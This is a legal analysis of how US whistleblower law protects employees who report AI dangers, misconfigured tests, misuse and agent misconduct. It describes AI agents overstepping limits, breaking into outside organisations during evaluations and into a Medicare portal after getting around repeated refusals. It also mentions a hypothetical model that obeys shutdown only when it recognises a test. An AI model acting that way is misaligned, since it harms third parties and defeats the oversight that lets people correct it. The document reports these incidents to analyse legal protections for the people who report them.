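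A warning about the robot would probably meet the danger test more easily than one about the model, because the robot's harm is likely and close, and anyone can see how it would happen. The warning about the model is stronger only on the size of the harm. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, it would take about 693 years for an attack to become more likely than not, and the laboratory's lawyer would certainly use that figure.

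A warning about the model could still be protected, because the Federal Circuit set no minimum probability of harm in *Chambers*. The reactor in the Senate's example might also run for years without an accident, but the engineer who reports it has an advantage because she can point to the inadequate cooling system.

A tribunal would also want to know where the 1-in-1,000 estimate came from. For an AI model, it would probably come from multiplying guesses, such as a 1-in-10 chance each that somebody tries, that they get past the safeguards and that the attack works. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the yearly chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. The expected harm would range from about 0.4 people to 270, and at the low end the robot would be the greater danger.

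The tester would do better to report each step separately, with its evidence. A tribunal can check a claim that a filter missed 30 of 100 requests, but it can hardly assess a total based partly on guesses.

### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training models. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

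Coxon left by choice, so this is not a retaliation case. Also, neither Part 708 nor section 4712 protects a post to the general public. But suppose a researcher at a national laboratory had sent the same words to its compliance office, and the laboratory had fired her for it.

She could easily show that human extinction is a substantial harm, and she would have some support on likelihood. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, ten times the chance in the invented example. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on how to supervise advanced AI, also backed him, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. Support from experts at the company is some evidence that the fear is reasonable, though it is still their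 personal judgement.

The warning would probably fail anyway because it is not specific. It identifies no model, no planned event and no failure that would lead to anyone's death. Chambers's prediction of deaths failed even though it was more specific, naming the shortage that would cause them.

Coxon's later remarks would make the claim even harder to make, because a laboratory could use them to argue that its researcher had described no existing danger. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported. His concern was what competition might lead companies to do later, with more capable systems.

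Some of his other remarks suggest facts that could have helped. He said that companies under pressure to race have to "skip steps in the oversight process". If the researcher had seen her managers skip a step, she could name it and say what it was meant to prevent. He also said that models were becoming harder to monitor and now routinely recognised tests. She could report how often a particular model did so and how its behaviour changed when it did not detect a test.

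An employee might warn that on Monday her laboratory will give a new model control of the ventilation in a chemistry building. She might add that in 40 of 200 trials the model obeyed the shutdown command when it recognised a test and ignored it otherwise, that managers have cancelled the independent review, and that there is no manual override. Her warning would have a good chance of protection. She could also say that she fears for the human race, since Chambers's general complaint was accepted alongside her specific details, but this would not strengthen her claim.

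Coxon told CNN that current models might hack into something and cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. This more modest statement is also closer to a protected disclosure than his warning about extinction, and it could meet the test if he named the model and a water plant at risk.

### Is the test wrong for rare, extreme harms?

A law seems to have its priorities wrong if it protects a warning about a likely broken arm but not one about an unlikely massacre. Employees who warn of a kind of disaster that has never happened have no accident records to cite. If a tester is protected only once an engineered pandemic is probable and imminent, her warning may come too late to prevent it. This requirement also penalises honesty about uncertainty, since an employee who writes "this probably won't happen, but thousands could die if it does" gives her employer its best argument against protecting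 her.

The counterargument is that if severity could make up for missing detail, an employee who disliked a project could protect almost any complaint by adding that the project might end the world, even if she gave her managers nothing to check or fix. Calculating expected harm doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on a probability that no tribunal could determine. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance gives eight.

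The critics have the better argument against requiring a tester to show that harm is probable, since that would exclude many of the warnings that matter most. But it is fair to require her to explain how people would get hurt, even when the harm is unlikely, and the engineer with the inadequate cooling system could do so.

A tribunal could accept this distinction and still follow *Chambers*. It could accept a lower probability when the potential harm is greater, provided that the employee had evidence for each step. But *Chambers* also excludes improbable dangers, and a cautious judge could treat a 1-in-1,000 chance as improbable even if it were well documented.

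## Misconfigured tests and overruled warnings as gross mismanagement

An employee who cannot show that anyone is likely to get hurt may still be able to show that managers are running AI tests badly. Part 708 and section 4712 both protect reports of gross mismanagement, even when those reports do not reveal a danger to health or safety. However, managers may lawfully make decisions their staff think are wrong.

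On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On September 29, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of testing. If either had happened at a national laboratory, a tribunal deciding whether it was gross mismanagement would probably start with the precedent from a dispute about college courses on an air base.

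### An education officer who criticised new standards

John White ran the off-duty education programmes at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where outside colleges taught the courses. During 1991 and early 1992 the Air Force was drawing up new standards for these colleges, called the Bright Flag Quality Education System, on matters including classroom hours, placement tests and library resources. Colleges complained to White that the standards duplicated regional accreditation, cost too much and were academically unsound.

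White passed the complaints on in February 1992, but the Air Force did nothing. At a meeting on May 4 he repeated them and said that some colleges were threatening to leave, which would give junior airmen fewer chances to study. On June 1 the Air Force moved him to an administrative job at the same pay because it had "lost confidence" in his ability to support the standards.

An administrative judge rejected his retaliation claim that October. The case then went back and forth for 12 years:

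| Year | Tribunal | Was his disclosure protected? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Merit Systems Protection Board | Yes | Many colleges and other education officers shared his concerns |
| 1999 | Federal Circuit | Sent back to the Board | Shared opinions are not enough, and the Board had not examined the evidence for itself |
| After 1999 | Administrative judge | Yes | Colleges might have left, damaging the Air Force's education mission |
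| 2003 | Merit Systems Protection Board | No | The standards were a debatable policy decision |
| 2004 | Federal Circuit | No | The evidence supported the Board's finding |

The disinterested observer in the reasonable belief test comes from the Federal Circuit's *Lachance v. White* (1999). The court also told the Board to consider whether White and his supporters were biased or had something to gain. It said that any review would start with a presumption that officials had acted properly, which only "irrefragable proof" (proof nobody can refute) could overcome. In 2004 the same court clarified that whistleblowers do not have to meet that standard.

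### Why debatable judgment does not qualify

The Federal Circuit set out the current test in *John E. White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004). A lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only if it concerns a significant matter and the agency's error is so serious that reasonable people could not debate whether it was an error.

Dyk relied on a 1989 amendment in which Congress replaced "mismanagement" with "gross mismanagement". The 1999 opinion gives a more practical reason. Officials must answer for the results of their policies, while the employees who criticise those policies and the judges who review them do not. If every reasonable objection were protected, a tribunal would end up deciding how to run an education programme.

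White could not meet this test. He knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 colleges, but at least 50 took part in the programme, and some of the 13 objected only to particular requirements. The Air Force had dropped the standards by 1996, after an internal report called their benefits insignificant compared with the extra work and cost. Dyk held that this did not show the standards were indefensible in 1992. The report's author and White's own lawyer both conceded that experts could disagree about the standards.

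White lost, but much of the 2004 opinion helps employees. Dyk rejected the government's argument that criticism of a lawful policy is protected only if it reveals a gross waste of funds. He said an employee does not have to show that everyone agrees a policy is bad, since "not every policy-maker is necessarily a reasonable person". Managers can also commit gross mismanagement if, for example, inertia or reluctance to admit failure leads them to keep a policy that made sense when they adopted it.

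Under the opinion, if the facts available to an employee showed an indefensible error, the employer also cannot defeat her claim with facts she had no reasonable way of obtaining.

For comparison, Dyk cited *Coons v. Secretary of the Treasury*, a 2004 case about an allegation that the tax authorities had processed a large, fraudulent refund for a wealthy taxpayer. The Ninth Circuit held that this, if true, would be gross mismanagement rather than an ordinary disagreement between managers.

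The Merit Systems Protection Board's definition of gross mismanagement requires a substantial risk of significant harm to an agency's mission. *Stevens v. Merit System Protection Board*, a 2017 case, gives this definition alongside the White test. An employee must therefore show both that a great deal was at stake and that the managers were clearly wrong. The Federal Circuit (2025) was still applying both White rulings.

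The Energy Department's advice to contractors' employees is stricter. *DOE Contractor Employee Protection*, the department's guide to Part 708 for people without lawyers, says that gross mismanagement must include "an element of blatancy". The Merit Systems Protection Board had used the same phrase in 2003, but Dyk rejected it, and the Board has since corrected one of its judges for repeating it.

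Part 708 does not say that mismanagement must be blatant. In 2019, the Department of Energy's proposed *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* described the rule's protections as similar to those in the Whistleblower Protection Act. A tester could use both points to argue that the guide is out of date. But the Office of Hearings and Appeals wrote the guide and does not consider itself bound by the Act's case law, so she should be ready to show that the mismanagement was obvious.

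### What "of a Federal contract" adds

Section 4712 covers gross mismanagement only if it is "of a Federal contract or grant". The leading case on this part of the statute is the Eleventh Circuit's *Karen Fuerst v. The Housing Authority of the City of Atlanta, Georgia* (2022). Fuerst was the authority's deputy general counsel for real estate. Its new chief executive, Catherine Buell, wanted to withhold approval of a deal until a developer accepted worse terms. Fuerst warned that the delay could make both sides miss deadlines for tax credits and put a federal housing grant at risk. The authority fired her in March 2017.

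The department that made the grant told Fuerst that section 4712 did not cover her, and a district court agreed. Judge Branch, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, held that the section covered her because it expressly protects employees of organisations that receive federal grants. She adopted both White tests for section 4712 because its wording is so similar to the Whistleblower Protection Act's.

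Fuerst lost anyway because she had spoken too early. Branch wrote that the statute does not let an employee "blow the whistle before the foul". Buell's idea was still a proposal to a committee, and the developer might have agreed to new terms before the deadlines. Fuerst had also accepted that trying to renegotiate did no harm by itself.

The court did not have to decide how closely mismanagement must be connected to a contract, and the statute does not define mismanagement. It does define the neighbouring term "abuse of authority" as an arbitrary use of authority inconsistent with the agency's mission or the successful performance of a contract or grant. A tribunal could reasonably judge mismanagement by similar consequences.

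This requirement would be a serious obstacle for employees of AI companies. To rely on this part of section 4712, an engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI would need to show that the badly run test was part of the work under her employer's federal contract or otherwise threatened that contract. A laboratory's own tests are usually contract work, but the laboratory could argue that one bad test hardly affects a contract that pays for thousands of projects. Part 708 avoids the contract question because it refers only to "gross mismanagement".

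The Eleventh Circuit covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and none of the 17 national laboratories has its headquarters there. Courts elsewhere can decline to follow *Fuerst*, although they may well find it persuasive.

### A mistaken setting, a known fault and a deliberate risk

Anthropic described the evaluations in which its models breached three organisations as misconfigured. A laboratory in the same position would probably use the same word, because it suggests an accident rather than a management decision. Whether an employee's report revealed gross mismanagement would depend on what managers knew and when.

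Suppose first that an engineer at a laboratory enters one wrong setting, which lets AI agents reach the internet and break into an outside organisation's systems. The laboratory stops the test the same day. The setting was a clear error, so the rule about debatable judgment does not help the laboratory. But under the Energy Department's guide, gross mismanagement means more than simple negligence, and the Eleventh Circuit limited the term to particularly egregious conduct. A report of this mistake would probably not qualify as a disclosure of gross mismanagement, even if the break-in did a lot of damage.

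The tester might do better to report what allowed the mistake. If managers had never asked anyone to check that the agents were isolated before a test, that would be a failure of management, but she would still have to show that it was indefensible. If the laboratory had relied on an automatic check that had worked in 50 earlier tests, reasonable people could disagree about whether it needed a second check.

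The order of events matters more than the number of victims. One wrong setting, copied into every test, could lead to three break-ins before anyone noticed the first, but it would still be a single mistake. It would be much worse if managers learned of the first break-in and then started the next test with the same setting.

A known fault that managers leave uncorrected is the most likely of these situations to qualify as gross mismanagement. In a hypothetical case, the tester shows her manager a log of agents reaching the internet and tells him the repair will take an hour. He replies that he does not want to lose a day's results. Two weeks later the tests are still running with the fault uncorrected, and agents have entered a second organisation's network. She then reports all this to the compliance office.

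Her report would describe the kind of inertia that Dyk had in mind. She should also say what the manager's inaction puts at risk. For example, the department might suspend the laboratory's AI testing, or outside companies might stop lending it their models. Otherwise, she may prove that her manager behaved foolishly but not that the matter was significant enough to count as gross mismanagement.

The laboratory's best defence would be that her manager had a good reason to continue, for example because he had asked the network team to block the agents' traffic. If she could have seen that request in a shared list of repairs, a disinterested observer would take it into account. If he had made it in a private message, *White* suggests that the laboratory could not use it to show that her belief was unreasonable.

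A deliberate decision to accept a risk is the least likely to qualify as gross mismanagement. Suppose the laboratory's director asks five specialists whether agents should have internet access during a test. Two object, but the director allows it because the agents need to download software, and she assigns an operator to cut the connection if anything goes wrong. Her decision closely resembles the Air Force's, which a team of its own staff and outside experts helped develop. The tester may be right that the risk is too high, but reasonable people could disagree.

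A decision can still be indefensible after a review. If all five specialists knew that the switch for cutting the connection was broken, and the director went ahead without repairing it, there would be little to debate about that decision.

Under *Fuerst*, if the tester warns the director before the decision and the laboratory fires her for it, the laboratory can also argue that no mismanagement had yet occurred. This is perverse, because a warning is most useful when managers can still act on it. She could rely on the danger test instead, since a danger may qualify before the harm occurs, but she would need to show a threat to health or safety.

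She could also try to distinguish her case from *Fuerst*, in which the committee had not approved the plan and its effects depended on how the developer responded. If the director can order the test alone and has scheduled it for Monday, the decision is final even though the test has not begun. An employee who raised her concerns at the planning stage should therefore repeat them in writing after managers decide.

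### When executives dismiss a warning

The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had received and dismissed warnings. OpenAI had explained in August, before the Times report, that it did not connect the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. That explanation was therefore not a response to the report, and it describes a different failing. Missing the connection between several signals may be negligence, while ignoring a clear warning about a known fault can be gross mismanagement.

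"Dismissed" could mean that executives refused to look at the evidence, or that they studied it and disagreed. At a laboratory, a refusal to look would be much easier to present as gross mismanagement. An employee can show which happened by keeping the reply she received, including any reasons her managers gave.

Having several people give the same warning may not help much. White had the support of 13 colleges and other education officers, and still lost. Twenty testers who sign a letter saying that oversight is weak show that they agree, but they would have a stronger case if they wrote that one person reviews the alerts from 400 agents, that he opened a critical alert three days late in the last test, and that managers have planned a larger test with no change.

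The late alert strengthens the testers' case because it shows that the present arrangement has already failed. If the complaint were only about staffing, the laboratory might be right to reply that hiring more reviewers is an ordinary budget decision.

*Fuerst* gives some support to an employee who is alone in her concern. Branch wrote that courts should not treat colleagues' disagreement as proof that a whistleblower was unreasonable, because the colleagues may just be protecting their jobs. Branch's footnote left open whether this applies to people with legal duties to the employer, such as its lawyers.

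A later disaster does not determine whether a warning was protected either. Both sides in White's case relied on reports that came out after he spoke, and the Federal Circuit called them irrelevant except where they reflected information available to him at the time. If agents attacked an outside company a month after the testers' letter, an investigation could still help the testers by finding that the logs they described were already on the laboratory's server when they wrote it.

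It is also unclear whether section 4712 protects employees who complain only to the executives they blame. The Atlanta housing authority argued that Fuerst's disclosures were not protected because she had made them only to the alleged wrongdoers. She answered that nothing in the statute excludes such disclosures. The Eleventh Circuit did not decide the point because she lost on other grounds. The question should not arise under Part 708, where telling the employer is enough.

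### When managers ignore a written safety framework

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and what precautions they will take. A laboratory could adopt its own framework, which might require an independent engineer to confirm that a model cannot reach the internet before anyone tests its ability to attack networks. If managers skipped this step, the tester could report them.

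If the laboratory adopted the framework voluntarily, the report would probably fail the illegality test. According to the Energy Department's guide, a contractor's internal policy counts as a law, rule or regulation under Part 708 only if a law, rule or regulation requires its language. Section 4712 uses the same three words, so a purely voluntary promise is unlikely to be enough there either. Some proposals would expressly protect reports that a company has broken its own safety rules, but neither Part 708 nor section 4712 does now.

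The framework could still help the tester prove gross mismanagement. Managers who wrote that an independent check was essential will find it harder to claim that reasonable people could do without one. Breaking the framework does not prove gross mismanagement by itself, because a company may set rules stricter than any reasonable person would demand. If the framework allows exceptions and the director recorded her reasons for making one, the tester is probably challenging a debatable decision. If managers skipped the check to save time and told the department that it had taken place, the tester's case is far stronger, and she may also be reporting fraud.

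She should also check whose framework it is, because a model developer's promise about its own tests does not automatically bind a laboratory that uses the model.

If the laboratory's federal contract requires it to follow the framework, skipping the check is a failure to perform the contract, which makes it much easier to describe as mismanagement *of a federal contract*. The tester must still show that the failure was serious. Filing a safety report two days late would breach the contract without threatening its performance, but repeatedly running attack tests without the required isolation could threaten the whole testing programme. If a manager cancelled the check arbitrarily, the tester could also argue that this was an abuse of authority inconsistent with the contract's successful performance.

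Breaking a binding contract term does not automatically satisfy the illegality test, because a contract is not itself a law, rule or regulation. Busselman's case against Battelle gives the tester a partial answer, because the judge there looked at the regulations behind an internal policy. A tester should therefore find out whether a regulation requires the framework to be in the contract, because she could then cite that regulation.

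That would improve her position considerably. Dyk noted in *White* that the rule about debatable decisions does not apply to violations of statutes and regulations, so an employee can reasonably believe that a violation occurred even if that is debatable. She would no longer have to prove that no reasonable manager could have skipped the check, only that she could reasonably read the regulation as requiring it.

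Under Part 708 the violation must also be substantial. The department's guide gives the example of an employee who once worked 16.25 hours in a day when the state limit was 16. This was not substantial, but the guide says it might have been if it had happened regularly or the shift had been longer. By analogy, starting one test 15 minutes before the engineer signed the form would probably not qualify, while running a month of tests with no check probably would.

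## Unlawful use of AI and unauthorised acts by AI agents

Misuse usually fits the illegality test better than misalignment does, because a person has broken a rule that the employee can name. If a model opens private medical records on its own while doing another task, the employee may be just as alarmed as if her manager had ordered the search, but it is harder to say who broke which rule.

Even a whistleblower who reports misuse of AI has to identify a rule that counts as a "law, rule, or regulation". The president, the White House budget office and AI companies have all issued rules about AI, but not all of them qualify.

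### Which rules count

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI for the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. These agencies may not develop or use AI to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and their use of AI must respect the Constitution and privacy law. The memorandum covers any agency that uses national security systems and gives the Secretary of Energy several tasks, so it very probably applies to the Energy Department's weapons work.

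The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, questioned these promises in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying that the memorandum pays "lip service" to rights and privacy law.

It is unclear whether an employee who reports a breach of NSPM-11 has revealed a violation of a law, rule or regulation. The memorandum's statement that it creates no right enforceable in court does not settle the question, because the employee would be enforcing her rights under Part 708 or section 4712 and using the memorandum only to show that someone broke a rule. A laboratory could argue more strongly that the president was instructing officials, not making rules for private contractors.

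The ban on "unlawful" surveillance is also circular, since she needs some other law to determine what is unlawful. "Unauthorized" may cover slightly more, such as a search that an official runs without the approval his agency requires. Either way, she would do better to cite the underlying law first and the memorandum second.

No tribunal appears to have ruled on how these categories apply to AI. The table gives the likely answers.

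| Source of the rule | Does it count? | What the employee should check |
|---|---|---|
| The Constitution | Almost certainly | Whether the laboratory was acting for the government, which is what the Constitution mainly restrains |
| A statute, such as the Privacy Act | Yes | Whether an exception allows the use |
| A federal regulation | Yes | Whether it binds the laboratory or only the department |
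| NSPM-11 | Uncertain | Which law makes the conduct unlawful |
| A White House budget office memorandum | Uncertain | Whether a regulation or the contract applies it to the laboratory |
| A clause in a federal contract | Probably not by itself | Whether a regulation requires the clause |
| An AI company's use policy | Not by itself | Whether the laboratory's contract includes it, and why |

The budget office's main memorandum on AI, M-25-21 (April 2025), requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it and to assess its effects on people. It does not cover national security systems, but NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to write a policy for those systems that is as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate.

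An employee could argue that M-25-21 is a "rule" even if it is not a law or regulation. In MacLean's case, the Supreme Court gave weight to the difference between "law" and the longer phrase "law, rule, or regulation", which suggests that the longer phrase covers more. She would have a better chance reporting that managers had skipped a required test than reporting that they had ignored one of the memorandum's general goals.

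Some of these uncertain sources may become easier to use. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the policies in NSPM-11 will become contract requirements. If agencies imposed those requirements through a procurement regulation, an employee could cite the regulation.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

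AI companies forbid some uses of their models that the law may allow. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was largely about such uses.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the account Anthropic gave in an October 2026 court petition. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a use policy written for the government. That September, it insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On March 4, 2026, the department notified Anthropic that it was a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

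The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and held that the department had violated the company's First Amendment rights. On September 25 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised.

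The D.C. Circuit may still rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing in a November 18 filing. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

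Neither court appears to have decided whether any particular use of Claude for surveillance would be illegal, which is the question an employee would face. If she reports only that her laboratory used Claude in a way that Anthropic's policy forbids, she has revealed a breach of a company's terms, and the laboratory can answer that the use was lawful. "Mass surveillance" is not a legal category either, so she needs to say whose information the laboratory collected, how it did so and which law forbade that.

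Reports about weapons have a similar problem, because US law does not generally ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. An engineer who objects to such weapons on principle is in much the same position as Doyle, who argued against nuclear deterrence. If she reports that a project skipped a required review, she has identified a specific breach, though a tribunal would still have to accept that the directive is a "rule". The directive may also have changed, because NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days.

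NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Lau and colleagues write that many observers thought this was aimed at Anthropic. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation was retaliation for its speech about AI safety. Section 4712 could not have helped the company because it protects a contractor's employees, not the contractor. But an employee keeps her rights even if her employer could lose a contract over what she reports.

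### A search of former workers' medical records

Suppose a laboratory holds the medical records of 40,000 former nuclear workers for the Energy Department. A data engineer notices that a manager has connected an AI model to the records and asked it to list the people who have publicly criticised the department. She cannot find any document that authorises this.

Her strongest source is the Privacy Act of 1974. It limits how federal agencies may handle records about citizens and permanent residents that they look up by name or number, and it also covers contractors that run such a system for an agency. The Act forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement work. A list of the department's critics looks very much like such a record.

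She should report which records the model searched, who gave the order, what the model produced and why she thinks the Act forbids it. The model's accuracy matters little, because compiling an accurate list of critics could still be illegal. She also does not have to show that anyone on the list lost a job or a benefit.

The engineer may find it harder to show that the manager had no legal authority, because she must prove that something does not exist. Christopher's case helps her, because the evidence in it included his colleague's admission that he did not know whether the approval existed. If she asks the laboratory's privacy officer what authorises the search and he cannot say, she has similar evidence.

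The laboratory might reply that a published notice allowed the search. The Privacy Act requires agencies to describe their record systems, and the routine uses of those records, in the Federal Register. If the notice clearly covers the search, her belief is weak, because she could easily have found the notice. But if the laboratory relied on a classified order she could not have seen, the order should not count against her.

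The search could be lawful if the manager had instead asked the model to find people with early signs of lung disease so that the department could offer them a scan. If the department collected the records for medical screening, this use probably fits their purpose. An employee who simply dislikes an AI model reading medical files has not revealed a violation.

The law on other kinds of surveillance is less settled. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they made Google hand over location data for phones near a crime scene. If a laboratory's model tracked Americans with location data the government had bought from a broker, an employee could cite *Chatrie*, but buying data is different from compelling a company to provide it. *White* suggests that she does not need a settled answer, but under Part 708 the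 Doyle ruling makes a debatable claim riskier, especially if department officials have already said the practice is legal.

A headline about the law can also mislead an employee. Lau and colleagues report that Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, lapsed on June 12. If, in July, she saw a model analysing messages collected under Section 702, she might conclude that the collection was now illegal. But agencies were expected to continue under existing certifications until March 2027, as she could have learned from the same news reports. Much of this work would also fall within section 4712's intelligence exclusion or involve classified information.

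### An agent on a Medicare portal

In all these examples, a person chose how to use the model. But in June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal without anyone asking it to.

The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal.

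OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the effect "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

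Even so, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests and that the agent had found a way around the blocks, so it did more than open an unprotected page. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend".

### Can an act that nobody intended be a violation?

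The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. Its most relevant offence is *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. When Congress changed the required state of mind from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, a Senate committee said it did not want to punish mistaken or careless access. The Act can cover computers abroad if their use affects US commerce or communications.

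This makes it hard to describe the Medicare break-in as a crime under the Act. The agent cannot commit a crime because it is not a legal person. A company can, but its intent normally comes from the people who work for it, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to enter the portal or knew at the time that it had.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that spread between computers and disabled far more of them than he expected. The court held that the government had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage.

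Morris had designed his program to break into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had asked its agent to look up spending figures. OpenAI had told the agents in the Hugging Face attack to find and exploit flaws, but even they were supposed to stay within the test. *Morris* would be much more useful to an employee whose managers deliberately sent an agent into an outside network but did not expect it to do so much damage.

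Managers may be reckless if they run agents that they know often escape. Recklessness is worse than carelessness, but it is not obviously the same as intending a break-in.

Whether OpenAI broke Australian law is disputed. The Head Topics article *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent acted "without breaking any current law". It also reports that Australian police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they had not determined whether one took place. Some experts think the company should face charges, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Even if OpenAI did break Australian law, a US tribunal might not count the breach, because Part 708 and section 4712 do not specify whether "law" includes foreign law.

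An employee could still win without proving that anyone committed a crime, because she needs only a reasonable belief. Most people would think breaking into a government server is illegal, and a software engineer should not have to predict how a court would analyse intent. But a laboratory could argue that she knew the essential fact, that nobody had told the agent to break in. That argument would be stronger if she were a compliance lawyer.

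She can avoid much of this difficulty by looking for a rule that does not depend on intent. Pack did not have to show that Kiewit meant to lose its respirator records, because the regulation required the company to have them. A regulation might similarly require a laboratory to restrict which outside systems its software can reach, or to record what the software does. If the laboratory did not comply, she could report that failure whatever the agent or its managers intended.

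### What managers do after they find out

People can also break the law in how they respond to a break-in. OpenAI's security team found the Medicare incident while reviewing billions of agent runs and had documented it by August 12. OpenAI notified Services Australia on September 10, 29 days later and 83 days after the break-in. It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours.

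Albanese criticised the delay, but it was probably not a violation by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government accepted a review's recommendation to make reporting mandatory. It also agreed to consider criminal penalties, including an offence of failing to prevent an AI system's misconduct. If a reporting deadline were in force, an employee could use the dates alone to show that a company had violated it.

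At a national laboratory, the contract or a department security rule may already require managers to report certain incidents. An employee would need to check the exact wording of the requirement, because a rule about attacks on the laboratory's computers may not cover an attack by one of its AI agents.

Other responses are easier to fit within existing criminal law. Suppose an operator sees that an agent has entered a hospital's server and leaves it running for three more days because the data is useful. He has then chosen to let the access continue. Prosecutors could argue about whether failing to stop the agent counts as intentional access, but an employee who reported him would have a far better claim than one who could report only the first few minutes of access. If the operator told the agent to go back for more files, there would be little doubt that the access was intentional.

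Concealing an AI agent's break-in can be a crime even if the break-in itself was not. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal offence, and so is lying to a federal agency about something material. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission inquiry by hiding a hack of the company's data. Human hackers carried out that attack, but the obstruction charge concerned what Sullivan did afterwards. Similarly, if a laboratory manager deletes an agent's logs the night before Energy Department investigators arrive, an employee who reports the manager does not have to show that software can form an intention.

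### How serious, and how closely linked to a contract

If a national laboratory had run the agent in the Medicare incident, an employee who reported it would have to show a substantial violation under Part 708 or a link to a federal contract or grant under section 4712.

Under Part 708, the laboratory would point out that the agent obtained only aggregate statistics and file names, and that Australia's own government called the incident minor. The employee could answer that the agent got past repeated refusals and wrote a file to a foreign government's server. That seems more serious than sending sexually explicit material over a company's internet connection, which the Office of Hearings and Appeals has counted as substantial. She would probably meet the requirement if she could identify a law or regulation that she reasonably believed someone had broken.

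Section 4712 has no seriousness requirement, so the small amount of data would matter less. If the Energy Department paid for the agent's research, the link to a federal contract is clear. If a private sponsor had hired the laboratory to study health spending, the laboratory could argue that there was no link. She might reply that the agent ran on government-owned computers, which the laboratory may use only under the terms of its federal contract.

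An OpenAI employee who reported the real incident would find it harder to qualify for protection. OpenAI has a Defense Department contract, but the statute for defence contractors also requires a report of illegal conduct to relate to such a contract. An internal agent's research into Australian medical spending appears unrelated to one.

### Refusing to take part

An employee may want to refuse to carry out an unlawful use of AI rather than report it. Part 708 of the Code of Federal Regulations protects some refusals, but far fewer than reports. It covers a refusal only if the employee believed that taking part would violate a federal health or safety law, or if taking part would give her a reasonable fear of serious injury to herself, other employees or the public.

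This would not protect the data engineer if she refused to run the search for the department's critics, because the Privacy Act is not a health or safety law and nobody is likely to be injured. A tester who refused to restart agents that had broken into outside servers would face the same problem, unless she could explain how the next break-in might seriously injure someone.

A technician who refused to work beside a robot that had twice moved without warning would have a much better claim. A reasonable fear of serious injury is enough, so she would not need to identify a broken rule.

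Section 708.7 of the rule also requires that, before refusing, she ask her employer to correct the violation or remove the danger, and that the employer decline. Within 30 days after refusing, she must report the problem to one of Part 708's permitted recipients and explain why she refused. If she refuses without asking anyone to fix the robot, she could lose this protection even though her fear was reasonable.

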